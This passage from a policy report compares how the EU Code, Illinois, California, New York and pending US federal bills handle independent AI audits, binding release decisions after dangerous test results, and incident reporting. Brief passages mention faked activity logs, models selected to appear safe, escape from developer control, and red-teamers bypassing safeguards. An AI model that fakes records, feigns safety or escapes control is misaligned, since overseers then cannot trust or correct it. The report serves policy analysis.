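- *Resources.* They need money, information and enough time for the level of risk, since a shallow audit can give false assurance.
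- *Publication.* Their results go to the public or a regulator, with care for privacy, trade secrets and information that could help others build dangerous models.
- *Speed.* Developers often update released models, so outsiders must be able to assess a change quickly, before it takes effect.

### External evaluators under the EU Code

The AI Act lets a provider do all its adversarial testing in-house. The Code of Practice is stricter and requires signatories to have both their own staff and independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk. The independent evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience evaluating models and adequate information security, and they must agree to protect confidential business information. The signatory must give them adequate access, time and resources.

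The Code also forbids the company from storing or analysing the evaluators' inputs and the model's outputs without the evaluators' permission. This keeps the tests useful, because a developer that knows the questions can train a model to pass. Shevlane and colleagues had advised auditors to hold some evaluations back for the same reason.

A signatory does not need external evaluators for a risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model for that risk. It may also go without them if it searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In that case, it must allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and explain to the AI Office why it used no external evaluators. A company could avoid outsiders by setting its requirements so high that nobody met them, so how well the rule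 works depends largely on how closely the AI Office examines that explanation.

This duty became firmer and then narrower during drafting. The first draft, from November 2024, called for independent expert assessment as appropriate. By the third draft, from March 2025, outside assessment before release was a commitment with exceptions, and it covered systemic risk assessment more broadly, including model evaluations. The final text kept the exceptions but limited the requirement to model evaluations.

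The Code also gives outside researchers free access to a released model unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. Auditors have the smallest role, because the Code requires companies to get outside assurance about their procedures only where appropriate.

### The audits that American lawmakers removed

By contrast, SB 1047 would not have required external evaluation, but from 2026 developers would have had to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with the bill. The auditor would have seen unredacted documents, and the developer would have published a redacted report and sent it to the Attorney General. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 for three main reasons, none of which concerned audits.

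A summer 2025 version of SB 53 would have required annual audits of large developers from 2030, but amendments shortly before the final votes removed the clause. Senator Wiener was narrowing the bill at the time to meet opponents' concerns, which is probably why the clause was removed.

On outside evaluation, SB 53 retains only the requirement that large developers disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. A company that used none can comply by saying so. Readers can compare it with its competitors, but they cannot require it to use outside evaluators.

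New York's original RAISE Act also required annual audits. The state dropped them in March 2026, when it replaced most of the act with California's text, which no longer required them. Governor Hochul had objected to the original act's vagueness, so the loss of the audits may have been a side effect of the compromise.

### Illinois: an annual audit of the developer

Illinois restored the audit a little over three months later. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that the state Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 on 21 May and the House passed it by 110 to 0 on 27 May. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July and describes Illinois as the first state to require such audits.

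*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) notes that most of the Illinois law closely follows California's and New York's. The audit clause, however, probably comes from California's vetoed SB 1047, directly or through another text. SB 1047 wanted the auditor to judge the developer's internal controls in detail, and one of the points to cover was the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel". Illinois uses the same phrase in nearly the same sentence. Representative Daniel Didech, who took over as SB 315's lead sponsor in the House, had also proposed audits in an earlier Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*.

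According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audit works as follows.

1. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large if that is later, a large frontier developer hires an independent third party every year. The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the result.
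2. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have shown that it is competent, which includes experience in employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety.
3. The developer gives it all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents. To protect secrets, it may forbid note-taking or require the auditor to read on its premises.
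4. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes material deviations and the reasons for them, assesses internal controls, and sets out its own methods and conflicts of interest.
5. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General.

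The audit covers the section of the law on frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of internal-use assessments and false statements. The duty to report critical safety incidents is in a different section, so an auditor need not check whether the developer reported every incident. But the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents, so the auditor can check whether the developer followed those procedures.

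The clause does not give the auditor a right to test a model. An auditor who doubted a result could argue that repeating the test was reasonably necessary, but the developer could answer that its records already show whether the test took place. The Washington Examiner headline *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* therefore suggests more than the law requires. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification, which is accurate if "verification" means checking the company's conduct.

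Suppose the maker of Birch, the larger of the two invented models, has promised in its framework to have each new model attack simulated computer networks in 100 separate runs. In 2028 its auditor finds that the engineers stopped after ten. That is probably a material deviation, and if so, the report must describe and explain it. If the framework had promised only "network tests", ten runs would have complied, although they prove little. The auditor's recommendations concern how to improve compliance, so the law doesn't require the auditor to say that the test was too small.

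Of Anderljung and colleagues' conditions, the Illinois audit best meets the one on publication. Auditors get good access to documents but none to the model, and the audit has no minimum for time or money. An annual review also comes too late to assess an update before the developer releases it.

### California: rules for auditors without a duty to hire them

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, concerns "independent verification organizations", bodies that the state recognises as expert in assessing the risks of AI models. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, sets up a register of AI auditors.

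SB 813 began as a much more ambitious bill, as the digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. Its source was an organisation called Fathom, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). In the 2025 version, the Attorney General would have licensed private bodies to certify AI models, after approving their plans for risks including cyberattacks, CBRN threats, malign persuasion and models that act autonomously or escape. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. A January 2026 version replaced this with a state commission that would designate verification organisations, and the final law gave that task to the existing Government Operations Agency.

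The meaning of "audit" narrowed too. According to a California State Assembly analysis of a mid-2026 draft, a covered audit was one that verified whether a model complied with state law or assessed it against an advanced safety standard. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), covers audits of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that state law requires. California's definition moved from auditing the model to auditing the company, which the Illinois audit already did.

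By 1 January 2028 the agency must publish criteria for designating verification organisations and procedures for suspending them, for example over conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity. Applicants must name the benchmarks and methods they propose to use, so some may well test models. Verification organisations may charge market rates to the companies they assess, but their fees may not depend on the outcome. The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

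The law expressly makes hiring one of these organisations optional for developers, according to GovBuddy's copy of the text. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit that met a recognised standard is relevant evidence but does not settle the case.

The register under AB 1405 must open by 1 January 2029. From that date, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. Auditors must avoid interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, and may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register. The bill stalled in committee in August 2025, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research*, but the legislature later revived it.

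SB 53 contains no audit requirement, so California has so far regulated auditing services without requiring frontier developers to use them. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the two laws were a first step towards audit requirements and that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". New York's proposed RAISE Act 2.0 fits her prediction, as does the proposed federal FRONTIER Act, which relies on independent verifiers. Government institutes already test some models, but under voluntary agreements.

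| Text | What outsiders do | Compulsory? | May they test the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Evaluate the model for each systemic risk | For signatories, with two exceptions | Yes |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Audit compliance with the bill | Yearly from 2026 | Not part of the audit |
| SB 53, summer 2025 version | Audit large developers | Yearly from 2030 | Not part of the audit |
| SB 53 and final RAISE Act | Whatever the developer arranges | No, but the developer discloses how far they took part | If the developer agrees |
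| RAISE Act, original (replaced) | Audit compliance with the act | Yearly | Not part of the audit |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audit compliance with the rules on frameworks and reports | Yearly from 2028 | No stated right |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | Assess risks or audit a company's controls | No | If the developer agrees |

### Are there enough auditors, and can they be independent?

Shevlane and colleagues called the supply of outside auditors under-developed in 2023, and the later texts suggest that lawmakers still think so. The Code excuses companies that cannot find an evaluator, and Illinois delays its audits until 2028. California's criteria for verification organisations are due on the day the Illinois duty begins, so the first Illinois auditors may have to work without them. "Generally accepted auditing standards" offer limited help in the meantime, because accountants developed them for financial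 statements.

The shortage is a weaker objection to audits than to evaluations. Illinois requires audits only of developers with more than $500 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, which probably means a handful of reports a year. An accounting firm could check whether a promised study took place and hire a few specialists to interpret the records, which the Illinois wording on "contracting with" experts allows. Testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon takes much rarer skills, and EU rules require them for every new model that does not qualify for an exception. The delays are also a reasonable response to the shortage, since few firms will train auditors for a service nobody has to buy.

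Independence is harder to secure because in Illinois the developer chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor that hopes for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, even though its fee cannot depend on the result. The audit clause does not require companies to change auditors periodically or let the state assign them. Financial auditing has the same weakness, which is partly why a public regulator supervises the auditors of listed companies in the United States. California's power to suspend an organisation or strike an auditor off the register is a step toward such supervision, but Illinois's audit clause has no comparable scheme.

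Stricter independence rules would also shrink the small pool of qualified auditors. The 2025 text of AB 1405 barred an auditor from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed it in the previous 12 months. CalMatters' digest of the final law mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting a job during the audit and a general rule against compromising relationships. People who know frontier models well have often worked for the companies that build them, so the 12-month restrictions would have excluded some of the best candidates. They would also have reduced the most obvious temptation, which is to go easy on a company in the hope of being hired by it. Applying them only to the lead auditor might have kept most of the benefit while excluding fewer specialists.

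### Secrets and false assurance

Companies have good reasons to limit what outsiders see. Shevlane and colleagues warned that published results could encourage others to build weapons, that criminals could train a model on the test questions, and that methods for eliciting a dangerous ability would work on similar models. On-site reading and redaction, which Illinois allows, address most of these risks when auditors review documents. Evaluators need deeper access, so the Code sets security and confidentiality requirements.

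The greater danger is that the company decides what outsiders may examine. OpenAI restricted METR and Redwood Research's access when they investigated the Hugging Face attack, but the investigators still found evidence of faked activity logs. Their work is evidence that outsiders can find important information, and that voluntary access leaves out the questions a company least wants to answer.

A statutory right to all reasonably necessary materials should work better, though the Illinois law does not say who decides what is necessary. Its audit clause also lets the company redact the report before the state sees it, even when the Attorney General asks for access. An official who suspects that a company has redacted an embarrassing finding would need some other power to obtain the full text.

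Anderljung and colleagues feared that shallow scrutiny would falsely reassure people. The Illinois audit could do so even if the auditor works carefully, because a company with an undemanding framework can follow it perfectly and receive a clean report, which customers may read as a finding that its models are safe. California came close to putting that mistake into law with the 2025 version of SB 813, which would have given certified developers an advantage in court.

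Audits are still useful because without one, outsiders can rarely tell whether a company ran the tests it promised. An Illinois developer's published report must also describe the auditor's methods and the kind of information reviewed, so a careful reader should be able to tell that the auditor examined records rather than a model. But an audit can be no more demanding than the framework it checks. None of these laws requires a large developer that has not signed the EU Code to have its model independently tested.

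## What must happen when a model tests as dangerous

An evaluator who finds a dangerous ability can report it, but someone must then decide whether the company may still release the model. The 2023 papers proposed that in the worst cases the test results should determine that decision. California's vetoed bill and New York's original law would have prohibited some releases, but neither state prohibits them today. The European Commission can require a company to withdraw a model, and members of Congress have proposed several ways to give the US government a similar power.

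### What the 2023 papers wanted a bad result to do

Shevlane and colleagues wrote that evaluation results would feed into risk assessments that "inform (or bind)" decisions about training, release and security. Later laws differ most on whether a result dictates the company's decision or is only one factor in it. The researchers were firmer about the worst cases, in which they wanted developers to delay or pause training, and they warned that even a small, restricted release of a capable and poorly aligned model could pose an extreme risk. They also suggested that regulators might one day keep a list of banned training methods and add to it when a developer reported an alarming result, but none of the later laws contains such a list.

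Anderljung and colleagues came closer to a binding rule. They proposed a deployment standard with four risk levels and illustrated each level with an imaginary system.

| Assessed risk | Example | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that can answer elementary-school questions about biology and some high-school ones | Releases it without extra restrictions |
| No severe risk found, but notable uncertainty | An assistant that reads and summarises scientific literature as well as a person but has no new insights | Monitors it closely after release, for example for 12 months |
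| Severe risk in some uses, but others are safe | An assistant that can help create vaccines but, without strong safeguards, could also predict which pathogens would escape the immunity they give | Releases it with guardrails and checks that they work |
| Severe risk that the developer cannot reduce with enough confidence | An assistant that can design a pathogen able to cause a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 and order its manufacture by itself | Does not release it, protects it from theft and considers deleting it |

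Under this scheme, a model with a dangerous ability can still be released if its safeguards are good enough. It is hard to judge how much confidence in the safeguards is enough, and the paper gives no figure. It also notes that release decisions should consider a model's benefits as well as its risks. In the 2023 survey of 51 experts, 93% agreed that companies should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

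A licence would go further, because the company would need permission before it acted. Anderljung and colleagues describe a deployment licence that would require a developer to show that it met set safety standards before releasing a model widely, much as a drug company must test a medicine before selling it. They doubt that this would be enough on its own, since thieves can steal a model before release and companies often use new models internally first. A second licence, for development, could require protection against theft and a risk assessment before each training run.

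There are precedents for controlling research as well as sales. In the United States, an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate even for test flights, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government and accept inspections. The paper also cites polls in which 52% and later 70% of respondents supported a regulator that approves certain AI systems in advance. Even so, it would reserve licensing for the riskiest activities.

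### The bans that California and New York considered

SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have turned the 2023 idea into a prohibition. A developer could not have released a model, or used it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, if there was "an unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. After the required assessment and any added safeguards, the developer would have had to judge whether the remaining risk was unreasonable.

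No official would have checked that judgement before release. The developer would have had up to 30 days after the first release to send the Attorney General a signed statement with the outcome of its assessment. The Attorney General could then have asked a court for an injunction, an order to stop. The bill set no numerical limit on risk, so a court would probably have decided what was unreasonable by the factors the bill listed for reasonable care. Developers would also have had to describe in advance the conditions under which they would shut a model down.

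Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), the original RAISE Act, soon proposed a similar ban. Under it, a large developer could not deploy a frontier model when deployment posed "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Deployment included the developer's own use of the model, again with exceptions for training, evaluation and legal compliance. As under SB 1047, the Attorney General could seek an injunction.

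Industry groups including the AI Alliance objected that developers cannot foresee every harmful use of their products, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. They also predicted that companies would keep advanced models out of New York rather than make them safer. The law partly answered the first objection. It attributed harm done by another person using the model to the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the misuse was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. The prediction is harder to assess because the state removed the ban in March 2026.

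Davis Wright Tremaine describes the 2026 amendments as a response to Governor Hochul's complaint that the original act was too vague. The phrase "unreasonable risk" fits that complaint because it specifies no test or threshold, although courts apply similar standards in negligence cases. Cooley points out that California's SB 53 contains no ban either, so removing New York's ban brought the two laws into line.

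The replacement text (New York State Senate, 2026) requires a large developer to describe how it reviews its assessments and safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy". The developer must therefore explain how test results affect that decision, but it may still release a dangerous model. Deployment now means only making a model available to others, and separate rules cover internal use.

New York did add one condition. According to Cooley, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. This looks a little like a licence, but the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, not safety test results.

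In both states, a test result can become a legal obstacle to release only if the company has made a promise in its own framework, such as a commitment to withhold any model above a certain threshold. A company that makes no such commitment can release the model as long as it publishes the required documents and does not mislead the public about the risk.

### Unacceptable risk in the EU

The EU Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to act on bad results. A signatory may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it has found the systemic risks acceptable. If it has not, or if it can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, it must add safeguards and assess the model again. If necessary, it must also keep the model off the market, restrict access to it, withdraw it or recall it.

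This rule is close to the fourth level in Anderljung and colleagues' scheme, but it covers development and use as well as release. Because each company writes its own risk tiers, a company with lenient tiers could find a model acceptable that a stricter competitor would withhold, unless the AI Office challenged it. Providers that have not signed have only the general duty in Article 55 of the AI Act to mitigate systemic risks.

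The AI Act also gives the European Commission a power over models whose providers misjudge the risk or ignore it. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, for example after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Under Article 93, it can then require the provider to:

- comply with its duties on documentation, copyright and representation in the EU;
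- reduce a systemic risk, if the evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about one;
- restrict access to the model, withdraw it or recall it.

The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. Article 93 describes these measures as requests, but the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply. Every measure must be "necessary and appropriate". Oddly, the Act ties only the milder demand for mitigation to the result of an evaluation, not the power to have a model withdrawn.

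The Commission has had these powers since 2 August 2026. Unlike licensing, they do not require a company to get the Commission's approval before launching a model. Withdrawing or recalling a model would achieve little once its files are on thousands of computers because, as Anderljung and colleagues noted, a developer can change how people use a deployed model only if copies have not spread.

### Voluntary government testing

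The US and British governments already test some models before release, by agreement with the companies. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their major new models before and after release. The institute is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Britain's AI Security Institute has similar arrangements with developers. Neither institute can block a release, so a company can consider the test results but still makes the decision itself.

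President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 follows this approach. MeriTalk reports that it directs agencies to create a framework under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The framework does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. The order covers only advanced cyber capabilities, so it does not apply to a model that could help someone make a biological weapon unless that model also has those capabilities.

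Voluntary testing gives governments experience with new models and gives companies access to expertise and classified knowledge they may lack. But a company unwilling to delay a launch can decline to take part, or it can release the model despite a warning. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, made this argument in November 2026 when he called for mandatory reviews. He added that private testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government.

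### Bills in Congress in December 2026

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is a bipartisan House bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) cites the congressional record and says the bill was introduced on 23 July 2026, while a law firm's later summary gives June. The bill would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold that the Commerce Department could adjust. Large developers would have to publish and follow a frontier AI framework, as they do in California. The very largest would also have to hire independent verifiers licensed by the department, but the models themselves would not need licenses.

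Its strongest power is the emergency order, with which the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use if the activity "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). No other text discussed here would let a US official stop both training and internal use on such a finding.

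*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is revising the bill and may proceed without Obernolte, who has not yet agreed to the changes. Her version would add audits and disclosure rules for recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to develop better AI while people play only a small part.

The American AI Security Act would come closest to requiring permission before release. Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on 10 November 2026, and it is before two House committees. According to MeriTalk, a developer would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model before first releasing it or deploying a substantially modified version. The developer would also have to share information about the model's training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look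 for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. MeriTalk does not list loss of control among the subjects of review.

The NSA would have 30 days to finish its review, with a possible 30-day extension. The company could generally release the model only if it carried out the agency's recommendations. If the government didn't finish its review in time, the company could go ahead.

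*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on a draft Senate bill that would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge a block in federal court. Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were leading the negotiations. By mid-September the negotiators had published no text, and they still disagreed about how much power to give the government and who should run the tests.

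Anthropic's draft bill would give the government a narrower power. The company has shared the draft privately with members of Congress, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Covered developers would have to test for serious risks and admit outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. The department could seek to halt a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or its escape from the developer's control. The department would also have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could suspend the model.

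Other proposals would go much further. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would prohibit the release of superintelligent systems and pause advanced AI development until Congress creates an agency to oversee it. Its co-sponsors include Ro Khanna, who had opposed SB 1047. Representative Ted Lieu plans to push for an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents.

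None of these proposals is law. Bills that Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, but President Trump, whose June order rejected mandatory licensing, can still veto bills. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, will be in the new House and wants federal safety standards that outsiders verify.

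### A dangerous result the day before release

Suppose the maker of Birch, the larger of the two invented models, plans to release it on 1 September 2027. On 31 August the company receives the results of a study in which 60 people with no training in biology tried to write a plan for making a biological weapon. Of the 30 who used Birch, 12 produced a plan that experts judged workable, compared with two of the 30 who had only the internet. The Birch group used a version without safeguards, but red-teamers then got the same help from the commercial version within an hour. The company has annual revenue of $600 million and has signed the EU Code.

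| Text | Must the company hold Birch back? | Who else could stop the release? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Yes, until the remaining risk is no longer unreasonable | A court, at the Attorney General's request |
| RAISE Act, original (replaced) | Yes, on the same standard | A court, at the Attorney General's request |
| SB 53 and final RAISE Act | Only if its own framework says so | A court could enforce the framework, but neither law gives an official a power to block a dangerous model |
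| EU Code and AI Act | Yes, on the EU market | The European Commission, under Article 93 |
| Executive Order 14409 | No | Nobody |
| FRONTIER Act (pending) | Only if its own framework says so, or under an emergency order | The Secretary of Commerce, if the risk is "imminent" |
| American AI Security Act (pending) | Generally yes, if it has not carried out the NSA's recommendations | The NSA, through its recommendations |
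| Anthropic's draft (not introduced) | Only under a court order | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |

In California and New York, the company could release Birch on schedule. When it did, it would have to publish a summary of the study and its results, although it could leave out details that might help someone build a weapon. It could not describe the biological risk as low. If the company had promised in its framework not to release such a model, it would have to wait or change the framework. The result is not a critical safety incident in either state, so the company would not have to report it as one before the launch.

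Under the Code, the company could not reasonably judge the risk acceptable while people could get past the safeguards so easily. It would have to strengthen them, test them again and update its report before selling Birch in the EU. But the Act's rules on placing a model on the market cover only the EU, so the company might still try to launch in the United States on 1 September, even though a weapon made with Birch's help could harm people anywhere.

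The original RAISE Act had a clause that could protect a company when another person caused the harm, as a terrorist using Birch would. The study would be strong evidence that the company could foresee this misuse, and the company might have prevented it by fixing the safeguards. The clause would therefore probably not have protected a company that knew the result and released the model anyway. The answer would be less clear if the company had never run the study, which gives a cautious lawyer a bad reason to advise against testing.

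Timing matters under the pending proposals as well. Anthropic's draft would give an outside evaluator 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department. If an outside evaluator had run this study, Birch could be on sale for two days before the department learned of the risk. Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA would already have had the model for a month or two and might have found the problem itself. If the NSA had missed its deadline, however, the bill would let the company release Birch, and it is unclear whether a result that arrived on the last day would reopen the review.

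### Should a test result be binding?

The strongest reason for a binding rule is that whoever receives a dangerous test result is under pressure to release the model anyway. Shortly before a release, the company has already spent heavily on the model, scheduled its launch and perhaps promised it to customers. A company that delays also loses ground to competitors that don't, so even a well-meaning company may prefer a rule that applies to everyone.

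Penalties after the event are a poor substitute for prevention when the possible harm is a pandemic, because a fine cannot compensate for thousands of deaths and a company may not have enough money to pay for the damage. Anderljung and colleagues wanted to regulate only models whose harms could be so serious that remedies afterwards would be insufficient.

Today's tests miss some dangerous models and flag some safe ones. Suppose that 10 of every 100 frontier models are dangerous, and that a test flags 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. It flags nine dangerous models and nine safe ones, and misses one dangerous model. If only two in 100 are dangerous, about five in six of the models it flags are safe. These figures are invented, but the pattern holds for any imperfect test of a rare danger. A rule that permanently banned every flagged model would block many useful ones,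 and people might put too much trust in the models that passed.

Binding rules can also make the tests less reliable. A company that will lose a launch if it finds a danger has a reason to look less carefully, as in the case of the lawyer above. Shevlane and colleagues also pointed out that if developers always reject models that fail alignment tests, they may, over many generations, select for training methods that produce models good at *appearing* safe. Both problems are stronger reasons to combine a binding rule with outside testers and tests that developers do not see than to let companies release models that have failed.

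A further dispute is over who decides how much danger is too much.

- *The company.* SB 53 and the EU Code leave the threshold to the developer. It knows the model best, but it also profits from a generous threshold.
- *A court.* SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act relied on the word "unreasonable", which can adapt to new evidence. A company would learn what it meant only after a lawsuit, and few judges have experience with tests of biological risk.
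- *An agency.* The NSA and the Commerce Department could build up expertise and compare models across companies. They could also become too close to the industry, or use the power for political ends, as Anderljung and colleagues warned.
- *The legislature.* Anthropic's draft fixes numbers of deaths and sums of money. These make the limits of the power clear, but a test rarely shows how many people a model would harm, so the department and the judge would still have to estimate it.

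The word "imminent" in the FRONTIER Act creates a similar difficulty. The study of Birch shows that novices can get dangerous help, but not that anyone plans to use it. The Secretary could argue that the danger becomes imminent once millions of people have access, and the company could reply that an attack would take months to prepare. If a court accepted the reply, the Secretary's power would not cover the kind of result that dangerous capability evaluations produce. Anthropic's "foreseeable, near-term" risk may be easier to prove, though a company could dispute "near-term" in the same way.

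Strict rules may drive companies to places with looser ones, as Anderljung and colleagues feared, and a government that can stop releases can also stop them without good reason. Court review reduces the danger of abuse. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would need a judge's approval before blocking a model, so a dangerous model could stay on sale during the case. Under the Senate draft, the government could apparently block a model first and defend the decision later, which could keep a safe model off the market. Blocking first is better for the gravest risks, provided that the court must rule quickly, because a mistaken release could kill people, while a mistaken delay usually costs money.

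Errors in the tests are also a reason to prefer a short compulsory hold to a permanent ban. A flagged model would stay off the market while independent evaluators repeated the test and the company improved its safeguards, so a false alarm would delay the release by weeks rather than prevent it. The American AI Security Act is close to this design, but its 30 days are very little time. The EU Code treats 20 business days, or about four weeks, as appropriate for most single evaluations, while the NSA would have to prepare its tests, run them for several dangers and write its recommendations within the 30 days. If the NSA lacked the staff to finish in time, the company could release the model without a completed review.

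## Reporting test results and incidents to governments

A government can stop a dangerous release only if it learns of the danger in time, and the developer usually learns first. The 2023 papers therefore proposed that regulators see evaluation results. For a little over a year, the US federal government required something close to that. The laws now in force require "incident reporting", a phrase the 2023 proposal also used, but mostly only after someone has been harmed.

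### A worrying result as an incident

Shevlane and colleagues defined incident reporting as a structured process in which developers share "concerning or otherwise noteworthy evaluation results" with other developers, third parties or regulators. A result could count as an incident before anyone was harmed, for example if tests showed that a half-trained model was good at designing pathogens.

The 2023 proposals described two benefits of reporting. Other developers could avoid training a system with the same problem, and a company that had to disclose a bad result would be easier to hold to account. A regulator that receives results from several companies can also notice a trend that none of them would see alone.

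The paper also recommended that developers publish results so that other scientists could build on them, and so that policymakers, the public and the developers' own leadership could see what a model could do, for instance in videos. But some results are dangerous to publish. The paper made a comparison with the atomic bomb, whose most important secret, on one view, was that it could be built. This is a good reason to send the most serious results to a regulator in confidence.

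The paper also uses the phrase in its everyday sense, for systems for telling a developer about problems with a model already in use. Lawmakers in the American states and the EU chose something closer to this second meaning.

### The federal reporting duty

Executive Order 14110 came closest to the first meaning. Section 4.2(a), in the Federal Register's official text, told the Secretary of Commerce to impose a reporting duty within 90 days. It applied to companies that were developing a covered model or had shown that they intended to. They had to give the government information "on an ongoing basis" about three subjects:

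- *Training.* Current and planned work on covered models, including the physical and digital protection of the training process against sophisticated attackers.
- *Model weights.* Who owned and held the weights, and how the company protected them.
- *Red-team tests.* How the model had performed, and what the company had done in response, such as adding safeguards.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards body, was to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run for four dangers: making it easier for non-state groups to obtain biological weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, using software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. Self-replication resembles the "self-proliferation" on Shevlane and colleagues' list, though the order cites no source for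 it.

The order did not require companies to run any of these tests, probably because of its legal basis. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry in support of national defence and lets the government collect information from companies about what they can produce. Using this law avoided the need for a vote in Congress. But a power to collect information is a weak basis for requiring tests, and even the reporting requirements stretched the law, because its main purpose is to secure supplies for national defence.

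A duty to report test results can encourage companies to test even when the law does not require testing. If a company leaves the section on biological weapons blank, the government learns that it did not test for that risk. Officials can ask why, and a company that expects the question has a reason to run the test. This works only if someone in government reads the reports and follows up.

### The proposed rule and the end of the duty

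The Commerce Department began collecting information before it had a permanent rule. In January 2024, the White House announced that the department was using the Defense Production Act to make developers report safety test results. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which was in charge, later referred to a pilot survey that year. The government did not publish the answers, so outsiders cannot tell how complete they were or whether any result changed a decision.

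In September 2024 the department proposed to make the collection regular, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). According to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, a company would notify the bureau every quarter if it was training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or planned to within six months. The bureau would then send it questions.

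According to WorldECR's *Commerce proposes new rules to monitor advanced AI capabilities* (2024), the answers would have covered development work, cybersecurity and the results of red-teaming for dangerous capabilities. Owners of very large computing clusters would also have had to report. The threshold was a theoretical speed of 10^20 operations per second, at which a cluster would take about twelve days to perform 10^26 operations. A government that knows where such clusters are can ask who is using them, even if a developer doesn't report its work.

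The six-month outlook was the rule's most useful feature, because officials would have learned about a model before it existed. The second stage also improved on the order. Officials could have asked whether a company had tested for a particular danger instead of waiting for results that might never arrive, though the company would still have been free to answer that it had not.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* places the revocation in section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148. Three days later, another order directed agencies to review what they had done under the revoked order and to suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy.

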